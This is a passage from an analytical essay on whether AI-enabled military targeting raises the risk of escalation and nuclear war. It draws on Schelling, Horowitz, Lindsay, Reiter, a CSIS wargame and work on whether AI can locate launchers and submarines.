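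Schelling found this kind of spiral harder to produce than the burglar story suggests. He gave each side a fixed chance of attacking when it should not, whether through irrationality or a mistaken launch, and assumed that both sides knew both figures. Under these assumptions, fear does not build up. If both figures are below the threshold, each side can see that neither has a reason to strike, and the risk stays the same. If either is even slightly above it, both sides attack, because the threatened side strikes to forestall an attack and its opponent, foreseeing this, strikes too. A known 30 per cent risk therefore adds no further danger if the threshold is 60 per cent, but makes war certain if the threshold is 25 per cent. The spiral requires uncertainty about what the other side believes, and governments in a real crisis are very uncertain about this.

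The chapter also shows that a side can do better without the ability to attack by surprise, which is a problem for anyone buying targeting software. Schelling sets the value of peace at 1, of simultaneous attack at 0, of a successful surprise attack at 0.5 and of suffering one at −0.5. Suppose one side faces a 60 per cent chance that its opponent will attack irrationally. Waiting is worth 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.1, and attacking is worth 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, so it attacks. The opponent anticipates this and attacks as well, and both get 0. If the first side could not achieve surprise, attacking would be worth 0 to it, so it would wait and get 0.1. This gain depends on the opponent being able to see that the capability is missing. Schelling concluded that there are "military capabilities we might prefer not to have".

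### Fear and false alarms

Schelling found a way for two rational governments' fears of surprise attack to reinforce each other, and this is the part of his chapter closest to modern targeting. A warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking plane. On a given budget, staff can make one mistake rarer only by making the other more common. A government that grows more afraid of surprise attack tells its staff to act on less evidence, which makes it more likely to "retaliate" against a seagull. Its opponent then has more to fear and lowers its own standard of evidence too.

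Staff who run a detection program face the same choice when they set the confidence score at which it raises an alert. In a simple model of the loop, the risk depends heavily on how strongly each side reacts to the other. Suppose each side's chance of attacking by mistake is 2 per cent plus some fraction of the other side's chance. If the fraction is one half, both chances settle at 4 per cent. If it is nine tenths, they settle at 20 per cent, and if it is one or more, they never settle. Faster targeting could plausibly raise the fraction, since staff would have less time to look into an alarm and more to lose by ignoring it. Nobody has measured the fraction for real forces.

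Both sides would gain if they agreed to be less jumpy, but Schelling recognized that such an agreement would be difficult because an inspector cannot check how long an officer will wait to be sure. A confidence score in a software file is no easier to inspect. Schelling also warned that some improvements in warning systems backfire because they lead each side to accept more false alarms.

The *a*/*b* calculation is crude, and including what it leaves out could change the answer. Leaders have more than two choices. They can scatter their launchers, raise the alert or call the enemy, and by waiting a day they may learn whether the alarm was real. Some effects of AI also raise the threshold. If software helps a side to hide its forces or to spot an attack early, *b* falls, and with *a* at 30 and *b* at 50 the threshold is back at 0.6. The enemy's surviving launchers may also aim better, which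 raises *a*. Trinkunas and Lin accept that adversaries may use the same technologies to restore the balance, though they think it is not yet clear how.

The biggest gap is that nobody knows how to measure *p*, the chance of an attack in the middle of a crisis. If leaders put it at 2 per cent, a fall in the threshold from 0.6 to 0.25 makes no difference to them, and the rarity of pre-emptive wars is at least consistent with such low estimates.

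### Flash war

Fighting could also start without a leader ordering an attack out of fear. Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms of autonomous drones operating close together during a severe political crisis. The software on each side has to react to signs of an attack within a fraction of a second, because a swarm that reacts too late may be destroyed. One program mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and makes its swarm dodge or fire. The other program detects this as a hostile move and responds, and the exchange spreads before any officer understands what caused it.

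Each army can test its software against copies of itself or a guess at how the enemy's software will behave, but not against the enemy's actual software, which is secret and may have changed recently. Altmann and Sauer conclude that the interaction of two fully autonomous swarms would be unpredictable. Their claim does not cover conflicts where only one side has such weapons, because nothing on the other side then reacts at machine speed and the loop does not form. People who repeat the claim often omit this limit.

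People who hold this view use civilian examples to show how two sensible rules can combine badly. In April 2011 the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon climbed within weeks to $23.7 million, because two sellers' pricing programs were reacting to each other. If one program always charges slightly less than its rival and the other always charges a quarter more, each rule is harmless alone, but together they raise the price by nearly a quarter every round, and a $50 book passes $23 million in about 60 rounds. One of the sellers eventually stepped in, before anyone had bought the book.

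The stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 did more damage. American share indexes, already down on the day, fell a further 5 to 6 per cent in minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Regulators traced much of the fall to a program that was selling 75,000 futures contracts at a pace tied to trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought some of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then stopped trading for five seconds, and prices steadied soon afterwards.

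Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked at the Pentagon, popularised the comparison with flash crashes. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), he argued that regulators had contained flash crashes by installing circuit breakers, rules that suspend trading when a price moves too quickly, but that battlefields have no equivalent. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he also asked whether military systems might escalate in ways that people would struggle to control.

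Three American officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), extended the idea beyond autonomous weapons. Their article opens with a fictional history in which American and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange in the western Pacific in May 2024. Neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons, and nobody is sure afterwards what caused the war. The story illustrates the risk without proving it, but its systems are closer to those armies now use. Most of the software in the wars of 2022 to 2026 recommends targets to people. If two headquarters each act within minutes on what their software recommends, and each program then treats the other side's strikes as new evidence of an offensive, the two sides can escalate in a loop even though people make the decisions.

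### How well the stock market comparison holds up

A stock exchange can halt all trading at once because it is a single place whose rules every trader has accepted. Altmann and Sauer stress that nobody has that authority over states. After the flash crash, exchanges also cancelled thousands of the worst trades, but deaths caused by a mistake in war cannot be undone. The comparison with trading therefore understates the risk.

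During the Cold War, both superpowers received false warnings of nuclear attack, some from sunlight reflecting off clouds and one from a training tape fed into a warning system by accident. People checked the warnings and held back. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov reported a malfunction when his system showed an American attack, and Horowitz points out that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. People had time to check because ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. Washington and Moscow also had a hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis, but a hotline helps only when there is time for people to talk.

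Armies could build their own circuit breakers. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, an American research centre, has proposed that they copy the stock-specific ones that markets adopted after 2010. A drone swarm could, for example, stop after ten shots and wait for a new order. But a side that pauses alone may lose to a side that does not. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal decisions to machines only where events outpaced human reactions, but that a competitor might be more willing to do so and the United States would have to decide how to compete. Altmann and Sauer considered an agreement to keep swarms apart, or to put nuclear weapons off limits to them, but doubted that any state with swarms would accept the loss of capability. Compliance would also be hard to check, because an army could change its software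 back minutes after the inspectors left.

In other respects, the comparison with trading overstates the danger. Trades take a tiny fraction of a second and cost almost nothing. Weapons have to travel, and a drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour needs 48 seconds to cover two kilometres. An army can also run out of drones. If the opposing forces are hundreds of kilometres apart, the flight time gives people a chance to notice that something is wrong. The argument is much stronger where the forces are already within range of each other, as two fleets in a narrow sea might be, or where the attack has no flight time, as with jamming and hacking.

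There is no public record of a flash war. Russia and Ukraine have sent huge numbers of drones at each other, many with some automation, but their war is a weak test of whether a flash war could happen. A Shahed flying toward a power station generally does not react to the interceptor chasing it, so there is no feedback loop between them that could escalate. The two countries were also already at war, so a skirmish that escalated this way would be hard to distinguish from the rest of the fighting.

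### Handing over decisions in advance

Horowitz has linked the speed of machines to the fears of leaders. His 2019 article *When Speed Kills* covers autonomous weapons and deterrence. In a talk on the same subject, he concentrated on two traits, faster operation and less human control over battlefield choices, according to GovAI's summary, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*. He has also warned that fighting at machine speed can bring quicker defeat as well as quicker victory, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*.

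Horowitz's 2026 article explains how this could make nuclear war more likely. Leaders may fear losing a conventional war so fast that they would have no time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. To guard against that, they may adopt *launch on warning* (firing before the incoming warheads land) or *pre-delegation* (giving commanders advance authority to launch). Both make a mistaken launch more likely, and the opponent knows it. In Schelling's terms, a government's step to protect itself raises the other side's *p*. Horowitz notes that other technologies, such as hypersonic missiles, can also speed up war. He thinks AI is distinctive in combining speed with a temptation to leave the judgment to the machine, and that people under time pressure are more likely to go with their first impression.

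In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), he, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green wrote that the need to fight at machine speed could increase the risk of unintended escalation, but that automation, if used well, could give decision-makers more time in a crisis.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, apply the worry about speed to smaller wars. No Cold War proxy war grew into a war between the superpowers. They attribute this to communication between the two capitals, decisions that could take hours, patrons' loose control over their clients, and nuclear red lines that both sides recognised. They expect AI to shorten decision times and make it harder for patrons to restrain their clients or deny involvement. Their estimates are qualitative, and they say that AI might also improve crisis management.

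Scharre's article mentions Chinese military academics who have similarly speculated about a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions. The phrase is a prediction, and not everyone who uses it is necessarily worried. A planner who believes in it has reason to fear that point and also reason to reach it first. SIPRI's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019) collects essays by East Asian researchers on the nuclear side of the question.

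The two governments have shown some shared concern. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026 American and Chinese officials met again to discuss AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*. The 2024 agreement would not stop two drone swarms from reacting to each other over a reef.

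### What should happen if the view is right

Horowitz's argument implies that nuclear states will move towards launch on warning and pre-delegation as conventional war speeds up, and that those least sure of their second-strike forces will go furthest. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, recommends that the alliance pre-delegate command authority for situations with very little time. She presents this as a way to avoid both escalation and paralysis, whereas Horowitz treats pre-delegation of nuclear authority as a danger. She also argues that offensive AI does not by itself raise or lower the nuclear threshold, because leaders respond to the target and the damage.

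If the view is right, states should also buy more of whatever AI targeting threatens. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition*, Nimra Javed, a researcher in Pakistani-administered Kashmir, expects larger stockpiles of missiles and drones, and more mobile launchers and decoys. She thinks states with small nuclear arsenals will feel the most pressure. The spending is poor evidence for the view, though. Javed reports that the US Navy asked for a 1,200 per cent increase in Tomahawk production after the Iran war, but says nothing shows that decision-support software caused the demand. More launchers and decoys would also make a first strike less attractive, so buying them could calm the next crisis.

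Outsiders could learn more from how a crisis unfolds. If Schelling's logic holds, opponents should strike earlier than they used to, and should first attack the radars, satellites and data links that feed the other side's software, since cutting off that data is the quickest way to reduce *b*. A flash war would instead appear as a series of strikes and counterstrikes seconds apart, with no human order between them. Armies keep records of such exchanges secret. Altmann and Sauer suggest installing "glass boxes" in weapons to store the sensor and control data from just before each attack, so that investigators could later check whether a person had been in control.

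The view also implies that crises should escalate faster where both sides have fast targeting systems than where only one does. India and Pakistan are the pair to watch. Saima Afzal, who studies South Asian security, argues in Asia Times that both are building systems to speed up decisions in a region where crises already move quickly, and that the result could be a high-speed feedback loop. But she credits restraint, back-channel talks and outside mediation with keeping the May 2025 fighting limited. That episode is weak evidence for or against the view, because it is unclear whether Pakistan was using AI to find targets. A later crisis in which both countries used such systems, and neither struck sooner or delegated more than in 2025, would count against the view.

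## The view that the effect is small or steadying

Some analysts doubt that AI targeting will do much to escalate conflicts, arguing that fear and new technology have historically rarely caused wars or made them grow. Others expect it to steady a crisis by preventing some mistakes, helping each side hide its forces and making commanders wary of their own machines. The evidence for these arguments is uneven.

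### Few wars have started from fear of attack

Schelling's spiral depends on governments attacking because they expect to be attacked. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the American political scientist Dan Reiter examined the wars between states since 1816 and found three in which the attacker moved mainly because it expected the other side to strike soon: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack on its Arab neighbours in June 1967. That is less than 4 per cent of the 79 major wars between states on a standard list covering 1816 to 1997.

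Betts (2003) explains in *Striking First* why the number is so low. An army that calls up reserves and moves tanks to the border may be planning an attack or guarding against one, and the other side can rarely be sure which. Starting a war is certain to bring losses, but the chance that the enemy will strike is always below 100 per cent. Betts thinks pre-emption is right only if a government has fully reliable intelligence of a coming attack and if striking first would reduce the damage, conditions he calls "two big ifs".

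AI target identification mostly affects the second condition. If it lets a side destroy more of the enemy's launchers, striking first reduces the damage that side suffers, which is the fall in *a* in Schelling's calculation. It affects the first condition much less, because counting launchers as they leave a base does not show why they left. If doubt about the enemy's intentions is what usually restrains leaders, better targeting leaves that restraint in place.

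The three wars on Reiter's list also had causes that targeting software would not have changed. In 1914 the great powers' plans depended on mobilising quickly, so once one began mobilising, the others felt they had to follow. In 1967 Israel could not keep its reservists under arms for long without risking economic collapse. In Korea, China feared that American forces would move against it after reaching the Yalu, though Betts thinks they almost certainly would not have. But the Israeli case also supports the opposing view, since the attack was attractive partly because Israel could destroy Egyptian aircraft on the ground, and good targeting software offers that kind of advantage to more governments.

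Reiter counted only wars, so his total leaves out crises that nearly became wars. Betts mentions the Cuban Missile Crisis, when American nuclear bombers were on hair-trigger alert, as one that could have turned out like 1914 or worse. The low count is also less reassuring because one of the three wars is the First World War.

The count would be higher if it included *preventive* wars, which a government starts because it expects to be in a worse position later, even though no attack is imminent. In *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, Lindley (2006) looked through the same 79 wars for those in which a state content with the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it. He treated these as pre-emptive or preventive, and estimated that they made up 29 per cent of the total, or about 23 wars. Other codings gave between 19 and 33 per cent. Lindley could not separate the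 two types because his data do not show how close the threat was. If Reiter is right that only three wars were pre-emptive, most of those Lindley counted were preventive.

AI targeting could also tempt a government into a preventive war. A state whose software is well ahead, but which expects its rival to catch up in two years, has a reason to attack now. Reiter's result does not address that danger. Lindley also reports that states that started wars won 73 per cent of them in the 19th century but only 33 per cent after 1945, which he takes as a sign that more governments misjudged their chances. Similar software on both sides might produce similar estimates of who would win, and so prevent some of these wars if the estimates were right.

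### Weapons and the decision to escalate

A war can also escalate after it has started. Talmadge (2019), in *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks*, used three Cold War cases to test whether new technology had driven escalation that would not otherwise have happened. The cases largely cast doubt on this idea. Talmadge concluded that technology is more likely an intervening variable, meaning that it helps leaders carry out a decision to escalate made for political reasons.

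*The People Behind the Guns*, published by South Asian Voices, describes a 1954 NATO strategy known as MC 48, which threatened massive nuclear retaliation when the means of carrying it out were still rudimentary. Policymakers became more cautious as the weapons improved and the plan became feasible, whereas the threats should have grown if technology had been driving policy. In a talk at Stanford, *Assessing the Role of Emerging Technologies in Wartime Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Talmadge gave a preliminary finding from past conflicts that where new weapons did raise the danger, policymakers had usually intended it, and mistakes or accidents were seldom the reason.

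South Asian Voices finds the same pattern in two crises between India and Pakistan, in which new weapons did not prompt the decision to use force. Pakistan sent forces into the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons, but it used an old plan and had political aims that predated the tests. In February 2019 India bombed a target inside Pakistan without Rafale fighter jets, though its prime minister, Narendra Modi, later said India had felt their absence in the air battle that followed.

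The same article argues that Cold War cases may not fit South Asia well. India and Pakistan share a contested border, skirmish often and are unequal in power, so a modest improvement on one side can make the other fear a first strike. Talmadge also accepts that technology can contribute to inadvertent escalation if it makes leaders think they would gain an advantage by moving first. Critics of AI targeting say it has this effect.

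Even if Talmadge is right, AI targeting could still be dangerous. A government might give its commanders advance authority to strike because the enemy's software is fast, and that would be no safer for being a deliberate choice. Three cases are also a small sample, and Cold War weapons could not select their own targets from a class of objects. The history is good evidence against the idea that new weapons force reluctant governments to escalate, but poor evidence about how two drone swarms would react to each other.

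### Why armies may change less than their software

Jon Lindsay, who studies military technology at the Georgia Institute of Technology, doubts that armies can use AI as fully as people alarmed about it assume. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, describes today's AI as automated prediction, which includes filling in missing information, such as identifying a blurred shape in a photograph. As prediction becomes easier, the things that go with it become more valuable, such as good data and judgment, which means deciding what matters and what to do about it. Armies at war are short of both, whereas companies have them because they work within stable laws, standards and markets.

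Lindsay compares war with eight conditions that suit machine learning, from a paper by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. They include clear goals, many past examples and a problem that does not change quickly. Lindsay finds all eight complicated in war, and only one, tolerance for error, looks easier to meet there than elsewhere. The need for a slowly changing problem is a difficulty for people who expect AI to speed up war, because a faster war changes faster and gives the software more chances to make mistakes.

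He also revisits a 1980s dispute in which the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for an automated shield against ballistic missiles. Parnas argued that the software would have to work the first time it was used in combat, that nobody could test it under realistic conditions, and that the enemy could change its missiles and decoys on the day of battle. Programmers normally repair military software in the field, and Parnas recalled debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

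Lindsay therefore expected headquarters to become more complicated and more dependent on people. He wrote that war at machine speed was "just 10 years away, and it always will be". A year later, in *The More Dismal Science* (2024), he noted that military journals were full of articles on how drones and automation were changing the fighting in Ukraine and the Levant. By 2026 the United States was using Maven against thousands of targets in Iran, and a Russian drone had apparently picked its own target in Zaporizhzhia. Lindsay's scepticism has proved a poor forecast of what AI could do in combat.

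His explanation has held up better. He expects automation to work where armies have turned a problem into a stable routine with plenty of data. In Ukraine the two armies have fought over similar ground for years with similar vehicles, and drone video often shows within minutes whether a strike worked. That is how Avengers Labs accumulated five million labelled frames. Two countries that have not fought each other recently have no comparable routine or data, so their software is likely to be least reliable in the first days of a crisis. Leaders who understand this have a reason to hesitate, but others may act on an untested list of targets that the software rates with high confidence, and their opponents may fear the software whether or not it works.

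If Lindsay is right, AI could make wars longer and wider even if it never causes a first strike. He expects an enemy that cannot beat an automated force in a set-piece battle to move the fighting into conditions the software was not trained for. The enemy may also attack civilians or drag the war out, because a side that fights with machines shows little of how much it is willing to suffer.

### Better identification and fewer mistakes

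Accidental escalation often begins when someone misidentifies something, as German crews did over London in August 1940. At the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis, a bear set off the intruder alarm at a military base near Duluth, Minnesota, and the alert spread to other bases in the region. At Volk airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm announcing the start of a war sounded by mistake. An officer realised the error before interceptors carrying nuclear weapons took off.

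Trinkunas and Lin, who retell the story from the work of the political scientist Scott Sagan, acknowledge that AI could help here. Good software for sorting intelligence might separate real signals from noise in a crisis, and satellites could give staff more time to understand what is happening. A camera with a recognition program could have told a bear from a saboteur. But it would not have stopped the wrong alarm at Volk, where the safeguard was a person with enough time to think.

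Targeting software can lower the error rate and still lead to more errors, because it also lets an army strike more often. If analysts working by hand get 2 per cent of targets wrong, an army that strikes 1,000 targets makes 20 mistakes. If software cuts the rate to 0.5 per cent but lets the army strike 10,000 targets, it makes 50. The American campaign in Iran averaged about 340 targets a day, and one of its strikes hit the school in Minab. A single mistake of that kind could bring another country into a war.

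This objection is weaker before fighting starts. In a crisis, armies mostly watch each other, and the errors that matter are those like mistaking an airliner for a bomber or a convoy of lorries for missile launchers. Better identification should reduce these errors without increasing the number of strikes. But it would not prevent inadvertent escalation, such as a strike on a launcher that the enemy counts among its nuclear forces.

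### Deception and the disarming first strike

AI can also help the side that is hiding. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), a book centered on deception, RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that analysts have focused too much on using AI to see through the fog of war, when armies can also use it to thicken the fog. A side can send false radio traffic, build decoys that fool the enemy's software, and feed misleading data to the programs that collect it.

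Suppose a country has 20 mobile launchers and its enemy wants to destroy them all in one strike. If the enemy's software has a 95 per cent chance of finding each launcher, and the chances are independent, it has only a 36 per cent chance of finding all 20. If the country also deploys 80 decoys that the software cannot tell from real launchers, and the enemy has 60 missiles that each destroy one target, an average of eight real launchers survive. The chance that the missiles destroy all 20 is less than one in 25,000.

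The attacker also doesn't know how many of the objects on its map are decoys. It cannot test its software against them before the war because, as Parnas argued, their characteristics are secret and the enemy can change them at the last moment. A leader looking at a map of 100 launchers therefore has little idea what a first strike would achieve. In Schelling's terms, deception raises *a* and makes any low estimate of *a* hard to trust. This fits Horowitz's argument that a state's confidence in its second-strike force shapes how much risk it takes with AI, because good decoys can give a state that confidence.

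The argument is weakest on warning systems, because each side can use the same methods to fool the other's. A government that can fool the enemy's sensors must assume that the enemy can fool its own. A quiet screen may then mean that nothing is happening or that false data is hiding an attack. If the government responds by raising its alert level or requiring fewer signals before it fires, the decoys that protected its launchers have helped make the crisis more dangerous.

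Deception also deters only if the opponent knows about it. A country with excellent secret decoys gets no benefit from them in a crisis if its opponent believes it has found every launcher, because the opponent may still attack and learn about the surviving launchers only when they fire. The country has to let the opponent know that decoys exist without showing which ones they are.

### Whether fear of error makes leaders careful

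A last argument is that the risk of error could make people more cautious. Avey (2023), reviewing recent books by scholars who doubt that nuclear weapons have made the world much more peaceful, notes that their own arguments support one source of restraint. When two states can destroy each other, fear of accidental escalation discourages war. AI targeting systems that everyone knows to be fallible could strengthen that fear. An admiral who suspects that the other side's software may misread a manoeuvre has a reason to keep the ships further away.

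*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports on two tabletop exercises held in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of experience in national security. The players advised a fictional country, Green, whose ally Orange had a dispute at sea with Purple. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike. The researchers randomly assigned the players to two groups. The first received an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, and the second learned only that Purple had such systems, not how extensive they were or how it used them. The briefings were otherwise the same.

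Each exercise had three rounds. In the first, players chose three responses to a crisis from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options, graded from 1 to 6 by how much they escalated. In the second, Purple fired cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing about 20 of Orange's personnel and four Green advisers. In the third, Purple struck early-warning radars, satellites and bomber bases. In both of these rounds, players picked a military response and a part of Purple's network to attack, such as its sensors or communications. They also rated how likely their choice was to cause nuclear escalation.

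The two groups did not differ significantly in their choice of options in the first round, in how escalatory those options were, in which parts of Purple's network they attacked, or in their estimates of nuclear risk. CSIS concluded that the balance of AI capabilities had not changed how players perceived the risk of escalation. Players in both groups looked for ways to calm the crisis. Some wanted a check on the algorithms' recommendations and were willing to slow operations to make time for diplomacy. Players who knew about Purple's AI discussed attacking Purple's decision-support systems in the hope of slowing the crisis.

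One significant difference came in the third round, when players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes and those who did not chose more aggressive conventional ones. The uninformed players reasoned that a strong blow might end the fighting and make up for what they did not know. The first round had shown signs of the same pattern, with 60 per cent of the uninformed group's choices at level 3 on the escalation scale, compared with 36 per cent of the informed group's. Uncertainty about the rival's AI seems to have made these players bolder once the fighting was serious, contrary to the argument that it encourages caution.

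The experiment is weaker evidence of a calming effect than the headline result suggests. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the experiment compared players who knew about the rival's systems with players who did not. CSIS itself says that future games should include a rival without AI. With only about 14 players in each group, a statistical test would reliably detect only a very large difference, such as three in ten players in one group making a choice that eight in ten made in the other. The one significant result may also be a false positive, because six comparisons at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce at least one about a quarter of the time if the comparisons were independent.

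The design also left out the spiral of mutual fear that worries people most. The researchers scripted Purple to escalate whatever Green did, so Purple could not become alarmed by Green's response and fire sooner. Both sides also had nuclear forces that would survive an attack, so the players never faced the use-or-lose pressure that makes a first strike tempting.

The players acted less cautiously than they talked. They worried that Purple's software might mistake extra surveillance flights for preparations to attack, but they sent the flights anyway because they thought the information was worth the risk. Officials in a real crisis might well do the same.

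Caution may also fade, since trust in new technology swings, as Horowitz describes. A commander who has seen the software work well for three years may check it less carefully in a crisis where it fails.

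## The view that it depends on whether nuclear forces can be found

Some analysts think that whether AI targeting makes a crisis more dangerous depends on which countries are involved. Two governments whose missile submarines nobody can find could both have very fast targeting software and still have little reason to strike first. If one of them instead relied on a few dozen launchers on a small road network, even mediocre software on the other side could make it fear losing its whole second-strike force.

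### Insecure states and dangerous uses of AI

Horowitz gives the fullest version of this view. He focuses on the systems where AI could do most harm, such as those that warn of a nuclear attack or order retaliation, and expects states that are confident in their second-strike forces to be less likely to use AI there in dangerous ways. A government that thinks its submarines will survive gains little from software that can retaliate within seconds, and the software might retaliate after a false alarm. If a government expects to lose all its nuclear forces in the first half hour, it may accept that risk because it might otherwise be unable to retaliate.

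Soviet leaders faced a similar choice late in the Cold War. They feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation, so their engineers designed a system called Perimeter. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In most of them, Perimeter would look for signs of a nuclear attack, try to reach the General Staff and, if nobody answered, pass launch authority to commanders in the field. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, report that Moscow considered a fully automatic version, nicknamed Dead Hand, and apparently rejected it. Even with that fear, the government left the launch decision to a person, though one much lower in the chain of command.

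The same pressure exists today. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes how hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones cut the time for responding to a first strike, which gives states a reason to automate retaliation. Horowitz's examples concern uncrewed weapons. Russia has described Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo, and Russian sources have speculated about uncrewed nuclear bombers. The United States decided against an uncrewed version of its new B-21 bomber, and the general in charge of the bomber force said in 2016 that he liked having a "man in the loop". Horowitz thinks this difference makes sense because Russia is weaker in conventional forces and may have to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. He expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be tempted too.

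Horowitz also gives reasons why most states might resist it. Armed forces want their systems to work and test them strictly, and leaders do not like to limit their own choices about nuclear use. War plans already allow for a sudden conventional defeat. A good detection program could also give leaders longer to think by spotting a launch sooner. Horowitz concedes that Russia is "a large caveat" to these arguments. He also suspects that autocrats may be more willing to hand nuclear tasks to machines, because they distrust their own officers and an algorithm cannot join a coup.

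The argument is weakest in how it treats a state's confidence in its second-strike forces. Horowitz describes this confidence as "independent of AI", but an opponent's AI may destroy it. If so, a state that was secure in 2020 could be insecure in 2030 without having changed anything itself, and his theory would then predict that it starts taking risks.

### Overtrust, undertrust and calibration

Trust in a new technology also changes over time, and Horowitz thinks the danger changes with it. He describes three periods. In the *automation bias* period, people believe the technology works better than it does. In the *trust gap* period, the technology has improved, but people have been disappointed and now trust it too little. In the *calibrated* period, people have learned from experience roughly how well it works.

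Horowitz expects the most trouble during the period of overtrust. In 2003, crews of American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down friendly aircraft after putting too much faith in the system's identification of them. In experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people monitoring a task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people with no aid. They missed events the aid had not flagged, and they followed its bad advice even when other, perfectly reliable instruments contradicted it. Trusting a nuclear warning algorithm this much would be unwise, since there are no records of real nuclear attacks to train it on and it would have to be trained on simulations. Leaders may also overrate their tracking software and take chances in a crisis because they think they know where the enemy's launchers are.

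Trusting AI too little is also dangerous, because an officer could ignore a program that has correctly identified an alarm as false. During the American Civil War, leading Union generals similarly preferred muzzle-loading guns to breech-loading and repeating rifles that were already mature.

Participants in the RAND workshops that Geist and Lohn describe also thought the riskiest period would come just after AI provided a new capability, such as tracking launchers, because errors and misunderstandings would be most likely then.

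Horowitz calls the model notional and notes that some products, such as DVD players, improved steadily without any burst of excessive hope. Accidents can also set an army back from trusting a system to abandoning it. A little undertrust may be useful in missile warning because it guards against automation bias. His research with Lauren Kahn suggests that people who know little about AI are the most overconfident, so training might shorten the dangerous period. On the nuclear question, he thinks the evidence is too thin to support "a strong empirical claim, or even a weak one".

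The model is also hard to test because almost any behaviour fits one of its three periods. An analyst could explain an accident as overtrust and a missed warning as undertrust after the event. Analysts could use the model to make predictions only if somebody measured officers' trust and the software's performance beforehand, and the armed forces that could do this are unlikely to publish the results.

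The risk also depends on how fast AI progresses. Horowitz thinks both very fast and very slow progress would be fairly safe, because the software would either work or not be used. He worries more about enthusiasm for the software growing faster than its reliability. Experts have disagreed widely about the pace. In a 2017 survey that Horowitz cites, AI researchers on average expected it to take about 45 years for an algorithm to do mathematical research by itself, but their answers ranged from about 15 years to almost 85. His scepticism about finding launchers and submarines assumes moderate progress, and he says the risk would be greater if AI and related technologies moved faster than most experts expected. But batteries, sensors and missiles also have to improve, and they may not improve as fast as software.

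### Whether AI can find launchers and submarines

States protect their nuclear weapons by putting them in hardened silos, hiding them and having many of them. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that technology was undermining the first two methods while cuts since the Cold War had weakened the third. According to International Security's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a summary of their article, an American submarine-launched warhead had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 per cent chance now. Most of that improvement comes from better guidance. AI matters more for hidden weapons. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great trouble finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press point out that the United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can process the data they collect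 much faster. *Against racing to AGI*, a paper from 2025, says more general AI could make it much easier to locate warheads, missiles and submarines.

Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, accepted the trend Lieber and Press describe but thought readers might overestimate it. Lieber and Press's most striking analysis of mobile missiles maps how much of North Korea's road network sensors could watch. They acknowledge in a footnote that the result does not carry over directly to countries as big as Russia and China. Because current information is secret, their evidence on submarines comes from the Cold War, when the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Ludvik concluded that nobody outside government can say how vulnerable submarines are today.

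The attacker also has to destroy a launcher after finding it. Geist and Lohn used a RAND model to calculate how many weapons that would take if the launcher kept moving after it was last seen. At 40 kilometres an hour, a truck can be nearly seven kilometres away after ten minutes. With a ten-minute flight time, the attacker would need three of the American Navy's 475-kiloton warheads for each launcher, or five of its 100-kiloton ones. Destroying 100 launchers would take 300 to 500 nuclear warheads, even if the software had pinpointed each launcher at the last sighting. One or two accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby could destroy a launcher, and conventional weapons might be enough from a few minutes' flight away. But the attacker would first have to move its forces close to the launchers, and the defender would probably notice.

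Newer work tends to suggest that the defender has the advantage, at least among the biggest powers. Glaser (2025), in *The end of MAD?*, introduced a set of articles on whether small satellites, machine learning and other technologies would let major powers destroy each other's ability to retaliate. He wrote that together they suggest American prospects of doing so are "poor and declining". On submarines, Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, noted that better sensors and uncrewed vehicles can help protect submarines as well as hunt them, and that geography and ocean conditions limit tracking. Horowitz adds that underwater drones have little room for batteries and that radio works badly through water, so a drone that finds a submarine may struggle to report it.

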